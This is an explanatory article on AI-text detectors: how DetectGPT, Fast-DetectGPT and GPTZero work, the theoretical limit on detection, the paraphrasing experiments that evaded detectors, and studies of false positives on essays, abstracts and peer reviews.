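# DetectGPT, GPTZero and the reliability of AI-text detection

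## How DetectGPT and GPTZero work

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Researchers had built several before 2023, but few people outside the field had a use for them until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and students began handing in essays it had written. On 2 January 2023, Edward Tian, a Princeton undergraduate, put a free detector called GPTZero online, which has since grown into a commercial product. Later in January, five researchers at Stanford published a method called DetectGPT. It stayed a research method, and other researchers have since built faster and more accurate detectors on the same idea.

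Even OpenAI had difficulty detecting AI-written text at the time. Its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a detector on 31 January. On a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector correctly identified 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly labelled 9% of the human-written ones as AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

### The basic terms

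A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word (a token) and writes by sampling from those probabilities. It can also score text written by someone else, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive token to get the probability of the whole passage. This number is tiny for anything longer than a phrase, so researchers use its logarithm, called the log probability. Log probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean the passage is more likely under the model. Perplexity is calculated from the average log probability per token, and is lower for more predictable text.

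AI-text detectors are broadly either zero-shot or trained. A zero-shot detector, such as DetectGPT, uses the probabilities a language model assigns to a text and needs no labelled examples. A trained detector is a classifier fitted to many texts labelled "human" or "machine". GPTZero was close to zero-shot at first and is now a trained detector.

Either kind of detector produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it labels a text as AI-written. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate, which is the share of AI-written texts that the detector labels correctly, and the false positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI-written.

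Research papers often report the AUROC instead of choosing a threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is a fair way to compare methods, but it does not show how many students a detector would wrongly flag. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A ranks 95% of human texts below every AI text and the other 5% above every AI text. Detector B ranks 95% of AI texts above every human text and the other 5% below every human text. With the right threshold, Detector B can catch 95% of AI texts without flagging any human text, while Detector A cannot catch any AI text without flagging at least 5% of human texts.

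The AUROC also depends heavily on which texts are tested. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's failed classifier scored 0.97 on its validation set and 0.66 on the challenge set.

### DetectGPT

The simplest zero-shot detector measures how likely a passage is under a language model and labels likely passages as machine-written, but it can mislabel predictable human prose. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring how the probability changes when the passage is slightly reworded. A model's output consists of phrasings to which the model assigns high probability, so most small rewordings should lower that probability. People choose words for other reasons, so rewording human text may raise or lower it.

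The procedure runs as follows:

1. Hide randomly chosen two-word spans of the passage until about 15% of its words are gone.
2. Have T5, a separate language model built to fill gaps, supply new words. Repeat this to get up to 100 slightly different rewrites.
3. Compute the log probability of the original and of every rewrite under the model suspected of writing the passage.
4. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's log probability.
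5. Divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, and label the passage machine-written if the result exceeds the threshold.

The quantity in step 4 is the perturbation discrepancy:

d = log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)]

Here x is the passage, x̃ a rewrite of it, p the probability under the suspected model and E the average over rewrites. The division in step 5 typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC. (The pseudo-code printed in the paper puts an extra square root over the standard deviation. That contradicts the paper's own description and looks like a misprint.)

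Suppose a passage has a log probability of −240, and its rewrites average −252 with a standard deviation of 6. The discrepancy is 12 and the score is 12 / 6 = 2.0, so with a threshold of 1 the detector would classify the passage as machine-written. Now suppose a person writes a formulaic paragraph with a log probability of −235, and its rewrites average −236 with the same standard deviation. This paragraph has a higher log probability than the first, so a detector that used only log probability would flag it. DetectGPT would not, because the paragraph's score is about 0.17, which is below the threshold.

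Mitchell and colleagues call the perturbation discrepancy a measure of curvature because it is the log probability at a point minus the average log probability nearby. Suppose the log probability is a function f of one variable. If x is at the top of a hill, f(x) is higher than the average of f a small step to the left and a small step to the right, and the gap is about minus half the second derivative times the square of the step. On an even slope, the two sides cancel and the gap is zero. With many variables, averaging over random directions gives minus half the sum of the second derivatives along all the axes (the trace of the Hessian matrix). A large positive discrepancy suggests that the passage lies near a local peak of the model's log probability.

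Text is not continuous, so the derivation assumes that T5 in effect takes a small random step in a space of meanings and then writes out the corresponding sentence. This makes the derivation an interpretation rather than a proof, though the experiments give it some support. Larger gap-filling models made detection more accurate, and filling the gaps with random words worked poorly. Random words damage any sensible sentence, whoever wrote it, so the drop in probability gives little information about the author.

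The original tests are dated because the models in them are old and mostly small. Mitchell and colleagues used five, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion. Each model continued human texts from their first 30 tokens, and the detector had to distinguish the continuations from the originals, with 500 samples for each combination of model and dataset. On news articles, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.87 for the best earlier zero-shot method, which uses the rank of each token in the model's list of likely next tokens. The figures were 0.92 and 0.87 on Wikipedia paragraphs, and 0.97 and 0.96 on stories.

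DetectGPT showed signs of weakening on larger models. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. For two models with 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 Jumbo, it averaged 0.83 over three kinds of text, compared with 0.82 for the better of two trained detectors. The trained detectors did well on English news, worse on medical answers, and failed altogether on German in a separate test. DetectGPT, which had no training set to overfit, did nearly as well in German as in English, and this was the best argument for the zero-shot approach in 2023.

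DetectGPT is hard to use in practice because it needs log probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which ChatGPT did not provide. A different model can score the text, but less accurately. The user also needs a rough idea of which model to suspect. The method is slow because, for each verdict, it has to rewrite the text about a hundred times and score every rewrite.

### Fast-DetectGPT

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is faster and more accurate than DetectGPT. It drops the rewrites. A language model processes the passage once and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that could have come next. Fast-DetectGPT compares the actual token with those alternatives, holding the preceding text fixed.

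In the invented sentence "The committee rejected the …", a model might give "proposal" a probability of 0.6, "plan" 0.3 and "idea" 0.1. A token drawn at random from these probabilities has an average log probability of −0.90. If the next word is "proposal", its log probability is −0.51, which is 0.39 above that average. If it is "idea", its log probability is −2.30, which is 1.40 below. The detector adds up these differences over the whole passage and divides the total by the standard deviation expected from random draws. Bao and colleagues found that machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0.

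Fast-DetectGPT is much faster than DetectGPT because it needs one pass over the passage instead of a hundred. On the same graphics processor, five runs over news articles took DetectGPT about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes, a speed-up of 340 times. Average AUROC on the five open models rose from 0.955 to 0.989. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, where both methods had to use another model for the scoring, it rose from 0.72 to 0.93. Bao and colleagues describe both gains as roughly 75%, meaning that the new method closed three quarters of the gap between the old score and a perfect one.

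Their paper also reports error rates at specific thresholds, and these support the warning above. For ChatGPT stories, the AUROC was 0.99, but the detector missed 13% of the machine text at a false positive rate of 1%. For GPT-4 stories, the AUROC was 0.96, and catching 89% of them required a false positive rate of nearly 10%.

Later work has tried to reduce the dependence on substitute scoring models. Companies that run closed models may reveal the probabilities of only the top few tokens at each position, and *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) estimates the rest from those few. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, it reached an average AUROC of about 0.95 on text from five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. *AdaDetectGPT* adds statistical guarantees on error rates and a component learned from training data, so it is no longer fully zero-shot.

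### GPTZero

Tian, then 22 and studying computer science, wrote GPTZero during his winter break. More than 30,000 people tried it within a week and the site crashed, according to *A college student created an app that can tell whether AI wrote* (Bowman, 2023), a story for the US broadcaster NPR. Tian acknowledged at the time that the program was not foolproof.

GPTZero's first version measured perplexity and "burstiness". Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* illustrates perplexity with a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". A language model would give "assistant" a high probability as the next word, so that word produces low perplexity, while "potato" produces high perplexity and points to a human author. As a rule of thumb, Tian classed text with a perplexity above 85 as human-written. Burstiness is the variation in perplexity across a text, and GPTZero treated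 low variation as a sign of machine writing. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes the calculation: a version of GPT-2 scores each sentence, and burstiness is the standard deviation of those scores. In an invented example, four sentences with perplexities of 20, 22, 21 and 19 have a burstiness of about 1, while four with perplexities of 15, 90, 40 and 120 have a burstiness above 40.

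Both measurements take little compute, and both tend to misclassify plain, regular human prose as AI-generated. Non-native speakers are the best-known group affected. DetectGPT reduces this risk somewhat by comparing a text with rewrites of it, which early GPTZero did not do.

The company replaced the approach with a trained neural network in autumn 2023, as GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* confirms. Tests of GPTZero from spring 2023 and from 2026 therefore evaluate different programs. Versions of the newer design also differ, and GPTZero's *AI Detection* says that academic papers often treat detectors as if they never changed. The criticism is correct, though it also helps the company explain its poor early results.

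*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), written by the company's staff and collaborators, gives the fullest account of the current design. It describes a classifier whose three main labels are human, mixed and AI. The mixed label removes an ambiguity in two-way detectors, where "50% AI" could mean either that a machine wrote half the text or that there is a 50% chance it wrote all of it. GPTZero gives a probability for each label and a separate AI probability for every sentence, and the network learns both tasks at once. It processes long documents in pieces, and a final adjustment shifts the output to reduce false positives.

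GPTZero divides its AI label into three finer ones: purely AI-written text, AI-written text that AI then paraphrased, and "polished" text, which a person wrote and a language model then edited for grammar or clarity. A student's own essay after a heavy AI proofread therefore falls under "AI" rather than "mixed" in this scheme.

GPTZero's training collection holds about 28 million documents. More than half are news and less than 1% are essays, although the developers can change the proportions during training. They also have to keep the network from relying on irrelevant differences between human and AI texts. In one set of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI texts were tidy, so a classifier could have scored very well from the spacing alone. The developers add machine text that has been run through paraphrasing tools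 to make evasion harder. The architecture and settings remain secret, so outsiders can test GPTZero but cannot rebuild it as they can DetectGPT.

The company behind GPTZero tested it on five kinds of text, with AI samples from four recent models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPTZero caught between 97.4% and 99.7% of the AI texts with a false positive rate below 1%. Fast-DetectGPT, with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, caught 33% of the AI essays and 0.1% of the AI product reviews. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares two language models, caught only 42% of the AI essays despite an AUROC of 0.84 on essays. Adam and colleagues blame the old open models that these methods use for scoring, which seems likely. However, the company has an interest in the results, and the paper's appendix describes different, older test sets from those in the main text, so a reader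 cannot be sure which texts produced the scores. Adam and colleagues also warn that tests on familiar kinds of data are "overly optimistic".

In June 2026 Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, agreed to acquire GPTZero. As of December 2026 the current version is 5.0, which keeps the three labels and attaches a confidence category to each verdict. GPTZero advertises a false positive rate below 0.03% for this version.

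### Seven detectors compared

In May 2026, Anand, Singh and colleagues published an outside comparison of detectors in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They needed to know which detectors they could rely on to study AI writing style. The strongest was Pangram, a commercial trained classifier. It labels the whole document and gives the fractions it attributes to a human, to AI and to a human with AI assistance.

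| Detector | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | commercial, trained | 0.982 |
| GPTZero | commercial, trained | 0.909 |
| ImBD | open, uses a fine-tuned scoring model | 0.897 |
| Originality.ai | commercial | 0.897 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | open, zero-shot | 0.875 |
| Binoculars | open, zero-shot | 0.815 |
| RAIDAR | open, classifies how a model rewrites the text | 0.542 |

The score is accuracy at a fixed threshold, meaning the share of texts the detector classified correctly when separating human writing from the output of eight open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Anand and colleagues preferred it to AUROC because they wanted to know how often a detector flags text. Accuracy combines missed AI text and wrongly flagged human text into one figure, so it doesn't show, for example, that Originality.ai caught more AI text than its rank suggests but also flagged more human text.

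GPTZero's second place reverses the order in the company's own paper, where GPTZero beat or roughly matched Pangram on every kind of text. The two tests used different AI models, and neither ranking necessarily holds for text from the largest commercial systems. The overall averages also hide weak results on scientific abstracts, where both Pangram and GPTZero scored only 0.600. Abstracts must have counted for little in those averages, since an unweighted average over the five kinds of text would give Pangram 0.915.

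In the same study, Anand and colleagues tested the best trained detectors on text from models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. The models continued the same human-written openings at both stages, and the researchers filtered out raw-model output that was garbled or repetitive. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the texts from the finished assistants and 9.2% of those from the raw models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. The two detectors therefore largely pick up the polished style of a chat assistant, and they mostly miss fluent machine prose that lacks it.

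## The theoretical limit on detection and the paraphrasing experiments

Every detector relies on differences between human and machine writing. If a language model wrote exactly as people do, no detector could work. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a theorem that sets an upper limit on any detector's AUROC. They also tested detectors on machine text that a second program had paraphrased, and the paraphrasing defeated several detectors of the time. The theorem is correct, but neither result shows that current models write indistinguishably from people.

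### The limit on AUROC

The theorem uses the total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. Suppose people answer an email with "Thanks" 50% of the time, "Thank you" 30% and "Cheers" 20%, while a model uses the same replies 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. The largest difference is for "Thank you", at 60% against 30%, so the TV is 0.3. A detector that flags every "Thank you" catches 60% of the model's replies and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones, and no other rule achieves a larger difference between those two rates.

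Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for every detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. Its detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. TV is the largest possible difference between these two probabilities over all sets of texts, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV.

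The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The curve lies inside a square with sides of length 1. The limit on the gap between the two rates keeps the curve out of a triangle in the top left corner, whose two equal sides have length 1 − TV. The triangle's area is (1 − TV)²/2, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which expands to the formula above.

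With a TV of 0.5, the AUROC can be at most 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it can be at most 0.595, which is not much better than chance. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 51% of machine texts if the TV is 0.5, and at most 11% if it is 0.1.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) expresses the same constraint as an error rate. If half of the texts come from a machine, even a detector with perfect knowledge of both distributions will misclassify at least (1 − TV)/2 of them, or a quarter when the TV is 0.5. Error-free detection requires a TV of 1, meaning that a person could never have written any text the model produces.

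### How far apart human and machine text are

The theorem does not establish that the total variation distance is small for any actual model. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models improve, and they offer two experiments as support. In one, larger neural networks imitated an artificial language more closely than smaller ones did. In the other, the estimated distance between web text and GPT-2 output fell as the model grew across four sizes.

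The GPT-2 experiment is weak evidence. There are too many possible passages to measure TV on real text directly, so the researchers sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This discards most of what distinguishes one passage from another and can only make the distance look smaller, so the true distance could have stayed high while the estimate fell.

Mitchell and colleagues replied that DetectGPT still had a high AUROC on the largest public models they could test, so TV may not closely track a model's size and ability. Their own results are mixed, since DetectGPT weakened on larger models. Even so, it averaged an AUROC of 0.83 on the two largest. By the theorem, no detector can reach that score unless the TV is at least 0.42, which is a considerable distance.

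They also suggested that training on human feedback could further weaken the link between a model's ability and TV, because such training no longer aims only to imitate human text. Anand and colleagues found that detectors flag finished chat assistants far more often than raw models, which fits this idea. The finding is not conclusive, because a detector trained on assistants' output might miss raw-model text simply for being unfamiliar.

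Results from recent detectors imply a much larger total variation distance. In the company's own tests, GPTZero caught at least 97.4% of AI texts with a false positive rate below 1%. If those figures are right, the distance was above 0.96 for the models and kinds of text tested. The theorem therefore allows very good detectors of unedited text from current chat assistants.

The distance also depends on whose writing counts as "human". Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language have different distributions of writing. The theorem's inequality applies to each group of writers separately. Suppose the TV between a model's text and one group's writing is 0.3. A detector that catches 90% of the model's text must then flag at least 60% of that group's writing, however rarely it flags anyone else's. Sadasivan and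 colleagues also conclude that if a model's text resembles the work of certain writers, a detector must either falsely flag many of them or miss much of the model's text.

Sadasivan and colleagues also answer a more technical objection, which they credit to John Kirchenbauer and co-workers. Computers pick tokens with pseudorandom numbers, and a short starting value called a seed determines the whole sequence. A model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, which puts the TV close to 1, so the theorem would place almost no limit on detection. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector could exploit this in a feasible computing time without knowing the seed. They prove that the original limit still holds for realistic detectors, apart from a negligible correction.

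### Evidence from many texts

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theorem is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many texts from the same source. If the texts are independent, small differences add up. As long as the total variation distance (TV) for a single text is above zero, the TV between collections of texts rises towards 1 as the collections grow.

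Detection gets easier with more samples. Suppose, for example, that one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1 for a single toss. A detector that guesses which coin was used from one toss has an AUROC of 0.55. If it counts the heads in ten tosses, its AUROC is about 0.67, and with 100 tosses it is about 0.92.

For text, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a required number of samples that grows in proportion to

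(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A))

where A is the desired AUROC. Halving the TV therefore quadruples the number of texts needed. Their main example is a social media account that may be a bot. An investigator can collect hundreds of its posts and judge them together, so detection may succeed even if each post alone is nearly uninformative.

A teacher with one short essay gains little from this. Its sentences share a topic and a writer, and each depends on the ones before it, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent texts. Sadasivan and colleagues make this point in their response and add that a teacher can hardly ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. Pooling a term's work helps only if the student used AI for all of it or none of it. Schnell notes that extra text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but its error may not approach zero without further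 assumptions about how human and AI writing differ.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) observe in their survey of this debate, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. The argument that more samples make detection easier is therefore useful to a social media company but much less useful to a school. A school can still detect AI use from one essay if the total variation distance between human and AI text is already large for a single essay, as it seems to be for unedited chatbot text.

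The argument also assumes that the machine's distribution stays fixed, but Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that repeated rewriting can bring it ever closer to a human one. Their proof assumes that any acceptable version of a text can be reached from any other through one-sentence changes, that samples of human writing are available, and that a single parameter describes human writing across topics.

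### Krishna and colleagues' experiment

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) measured how much paraphrasing reduced detection rates. Three language models wrote 300-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, and a separate model that the researchers had trained to paraphrase text rewrote them. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human texts, and noted that even this rate is probably too high in practice.

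The table gives the detection rates before and after the heaviest paraphrasing. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, OPT-13B has 13 billion and GPT-3.5 has 175 billion.

| Model that wrote the text | DetectGPT | GPTZero (early 2023) | OpenAI's 2023 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70.3% → 4.6% | 13.9% → 1.2% | 21.6% → 14.8% |
| OPT-13B | 14.3% → 0.3% | 8.7% → 1.0% | 11.3% → 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% before paraphrasing | 7.1% → 1.8% | 30.0% → 15.6% |

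In the best-known result, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. DetectGPT is especially vulnerable because it relies on a passage being near a peak in probability, and paraphrasing moves the passage away from that peak. The paraphrases mostly preserved the meaning. On an automatic measure of similarity, 94% of them were closer to their originals than the average human paraphrase is to its source.

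Most of the other figures were already low before paraphrasing. At this strict threshold, the detectors missed at least 70% of the unparaphrased GPT-3.5 text. The experiment is therefore as much evidence that the detectors of early 2023 were weak as that paraphrasing is effective.

### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence in which a company that runs a language model stores everything the model writes and lets people check a suspect passage against the records. The check does not depend on style, and a paraphrase keeps most of the original's content, so a search can still match it to its source.

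The researchers tested this on databases of 15 million stored outputs, again with a false positive rate of 1%. The search identified 97.3% of paraphrases when the stored texts resembled books and 80.4% when they resembled Wikipedia articles. With one million stored texts, the Wikipedia figure was 90.0%, so accuracy fell as the database grew. This is a concern because a popular service may answer millions of queries a day. The search also needed about 50 tokens of text to work well.

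The main drawback is the risk to privacy. The provider has to store every user's outputs, and a person who can query the database may learn whether a given text appeared in someone else's conversation. The method also cannot cover open models that people run on their own computers, since no company has a record of what those models write.

Krishna and colleagues argue that the AUROC theorem does not apply to retrieval, because searching a database of stored outputs works equally well however human the text sounds. It may be more accurate to say that the database changes what the detector compares. People rarely happen to write a passage that closely matches a stored one, so the total variation distance between human texts and paraphrases of stored texts is large. Sadasivan and colleagues later found that retrieval worked well after one paraphrase but fell close to chance after five successive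 ones, when they counted only the least detectable version of each passage.

### Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments

Sadasivan and colleagues tested detectors on passages of about 300 tokens, using news articles and text from a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. In their introduction, they report that paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.252. For a trained detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2 text, it cut the detection rate from 100% to 60% at a false positive rate of 1%.

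These headline figures are worse for the detectors than the paper's main results. After a single paraphrase, DetectGPT's AUROC was about 0.59 and the trained detector caught about 92% of the AI texts. The headline figures appear to come from a worst-case test, which counted only the least detectable of several paraphrases of each passage. In the latest version's tables, DetectGPT's AUROC on that test is 0.20 and the trained detector's detection rate is 79%.

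An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector tends to rank texts the wrong way round. At 0.252, a random paraphrased AI text scores above a random human text only about a quarter of the time. Reversing the detector's ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.748, so the scores still contain information. But the reversed detector would fail on ordinary AI text, and a user does not know whether somebody has paraphrased the passage.

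The paraphrased text was still very different from human writing. After one paraphrase, the trained detector had an AUROC of 0.995, which the theorem allows only if the TV is at least 0.9. One simple detector, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next token, improved from an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.92. Paraphrasing had removed the signals that DetectGPT relies on but left others in place. The experiment showed that some detectors are weak, but it did not produce the near-identical distributions for which the theorem rules out reliable detection.

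Even before any paraphrasing, the trained detector caught fewer than 1% of the GPT-2 texts in a collection of articles about subjects such as marketing and cybersecurity.

Human raters assessed some of the paraphrases and scored 70% well for preserving content and 89% well for grammar. The ratings cover only 20 source passages, each paraphrased five times in succession. They come from a separate experiment on watermarked text, meaning text in which the language model has left a deliberate statistical pattern, and that experiment used the larger paraphrasing model from Krishna and colleagues. The ratings therefore do not show that the paraphrases that defeated DetectGPT read well, and one example of those paraphrases in an early version of the paper has lost some of its capital letters.

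Both studies measured how often detectors missed AI text, so they do not show how often a detector wrongly flags human writing. They do show that a "human" verdict from these detectors was poor evidence that a person wrote the text. Developers have since added paraphrased text to their training data, but in a 2026 test, current commercial detectors still flagged under 4% of machine-rewritten abstracts after another automated rewrite.

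## How often detectors flag human and AI-edited writing

The safest way to measure false positives is to test a detector on writing from before ChatGPT, which could hardly have been written with a chatbot. In such tests, detectors flagged most of the essays by non-native speakers in 2023 and almost none of the admissions essays in 2026. AI-edited text, which a person drafted and a language model then reworded, is harder to assess because people disagree about which label is correct.

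### Essays by non-native writers in 2023

The best-known evidence of false positives comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The detectors flagged an average of 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and only two by none. The seven included the March 2023 version of GPTZero, but 61.2% is the average across all seven, not GPTZero's own rate.

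Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, because people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest.

The researchers then had ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary and tested them again. When it enriched the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the average flag rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When it simplified the word choice in the American essays, their rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Some of that rise may reflect detectors picking up ChatGPT's wording, but that cannot explain why they flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT had rewritten them. The detectors were evidently responding more to vocabulary than to who wrote the essays.

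The study was small, and the two groups differed in age and writing task as well as native language. The TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese website. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, and the researchers did not test DetectGPT. The results are good evidence against the detectors of early 2023, but they do not show that later ones have the same bias.

### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

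A much larger test of newer detectors found very few false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Each applicant wrote several essays of about 250 to 500 words. Because the 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, the researchers counted any flagged essay from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive.

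They used GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1. The table gives the range over those three years.

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
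| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The "mixed" label is much less reliable than the "AI" label. Pangram marked at least one essay as "AI" or "mixed" for 11.9% of the 2022 applicants, compared with 0.5% for "AI" alone. Rates were generally highest in 2022, so a few applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, which would make the true false positive rates slightly lower.

The rates per applicant are higher because each applicant had several essays. If each essay has a 2.8% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, an applicant with five essays has a 13% chance of at least one false flag. The observed rate of 11.9% is close to that, so the errors seem to be spread over many applicants rather than concentrated on a few whose style resembles a chatbot's.

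Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who submitted scores from the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. They did not publish the rates for each group. The detectors flagged so few essays that a small difference could have gone unnoticed, though a gap as large as the one in 2023 would have been obvious.

GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector, and they thank one of its staff for helpful conversations. They also chose the labels for their main analysis after seeing the error rates. More importantly, they could not measure how much AI text the detectors missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants and Pangram did so for 46%. These are flag rates (the share of texts labelled AI when their true origin is unknown), and the actual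 share of applicants who used AI could be higher.

The researchers also removed headers, essay questions and stray formatting marks before the final scoring. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays across all six years, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. Some of those 865 may have been AI-written. Still, a user who submits a file without cleaning it could see more false positives than the table shows.

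### Why the two results differ

Better detectors probably explain much of the gap. Most detectors tested in 2023 relied on GPT-2, while the newer GPTZero and Pangram are large trained classifiers. A rough comparison using the American eighth-graders' essays supports this explanation. The old detectors flagged 5.2% of those essays, at least 17 times the rate at which GPTZero flagged the admissions essays with high confidence, and limited English is unlikely to explain the higher rate.

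The writers and the texts also differed. Applicants to a competitive graduate programme probably write better English than the average TOEFL candidate, and they have time to revise, whereas TOEFL candidates write under time pressure. A TOEFL essay answers a general question, while an admissions essay describes the writer's own career and plans and so contains details that would be hard for a language model to predict.

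Neither study separates these causes. Running a current detector on the 91 TOEFL essays would not separate them either, because the essays have been public since 2023 and developers may have trained on them. New essays written under supervision by less proficient writers would be a better test. The admissions study provides evidence of a low false positive rate for fairly advanced non-native writers, but little evidence about people still learning basic English.

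### AI-edited abstracts

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15. With a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 336 abstracts from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Some of these flags may be correct, since some authors may have used AI. Pangram's rate ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology, and Karr and colleagues conclude that the detectors behave unevenly across disciplines. However, neither detector flagged any theology abstract from a decade earlier, so differences in how much each field uses AI seem a better explanation than uneven detection, though human academic style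 may also have changed.

Karr and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite every abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. When Gemini instead wrote a new abstract from the full article, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

The prompt asked Gemini to make each abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something. The paper calls this rewriting "light" and uses it as a stand-in for the AI help that many institutions allow, but acknowledges in an appendix that it is closer to generative rewriting than to grammar correction. The figures therefore do not measure how often detectors flag writers who use AI only to fix spelling and punctuation.

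### What counts as a false positive

When a researcher writes an abstract and a model rewords every sentence, a detector's flag is correct as a judgment of who chose the words, but wrong as a judgment that the researcher broke a rule allowing AI polishing but forbidding AI authorship. Karr and colleagues set out both readings. Under the first, Pangram's 64% flag rate is a detection rate and the other 36% are misses, while under the second it measures how often honest writers would come under suspicion.

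GPTZero's "AI" label includes human-written text that AI has rewritten. A student whose university permits such rewriting could therefore receive a label that is correct by GPTZero's definition but wrongly suggests the student broke the university's rules.

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, describe several competing definitions of AI-generated text. One sets a limit on the share of a document's tokens that came from a model. Another is applied to each sentence separately. A third depends on what the writer asked the model to do, so it could allow "fix my grammar" and forbid "write my argument". The same text can be acceptable under one definition and not under another. A detector that receives only the finished text cannot apply the third definition directly, because it doesn't have the writer's request.

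To compare the definitions, Dycke and colleagues collected more than 350 texts from 99 people and logged every edit and prompt. Most of the texts were written with a model's help. They found that detectors often worked well for some definitions but not for all.

### AI-polished peer reviews

Several scientific conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a language model but not generate the content. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors could enforce such a rule. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of human reviews from 2013–17 without changing the content. They discarded any polished review more than 25% longer than the original.

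| Label given to polished reviews | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| "Mixed" | 22.2% | 86.1% |
| "Human" | 74.7% | 10.5% |

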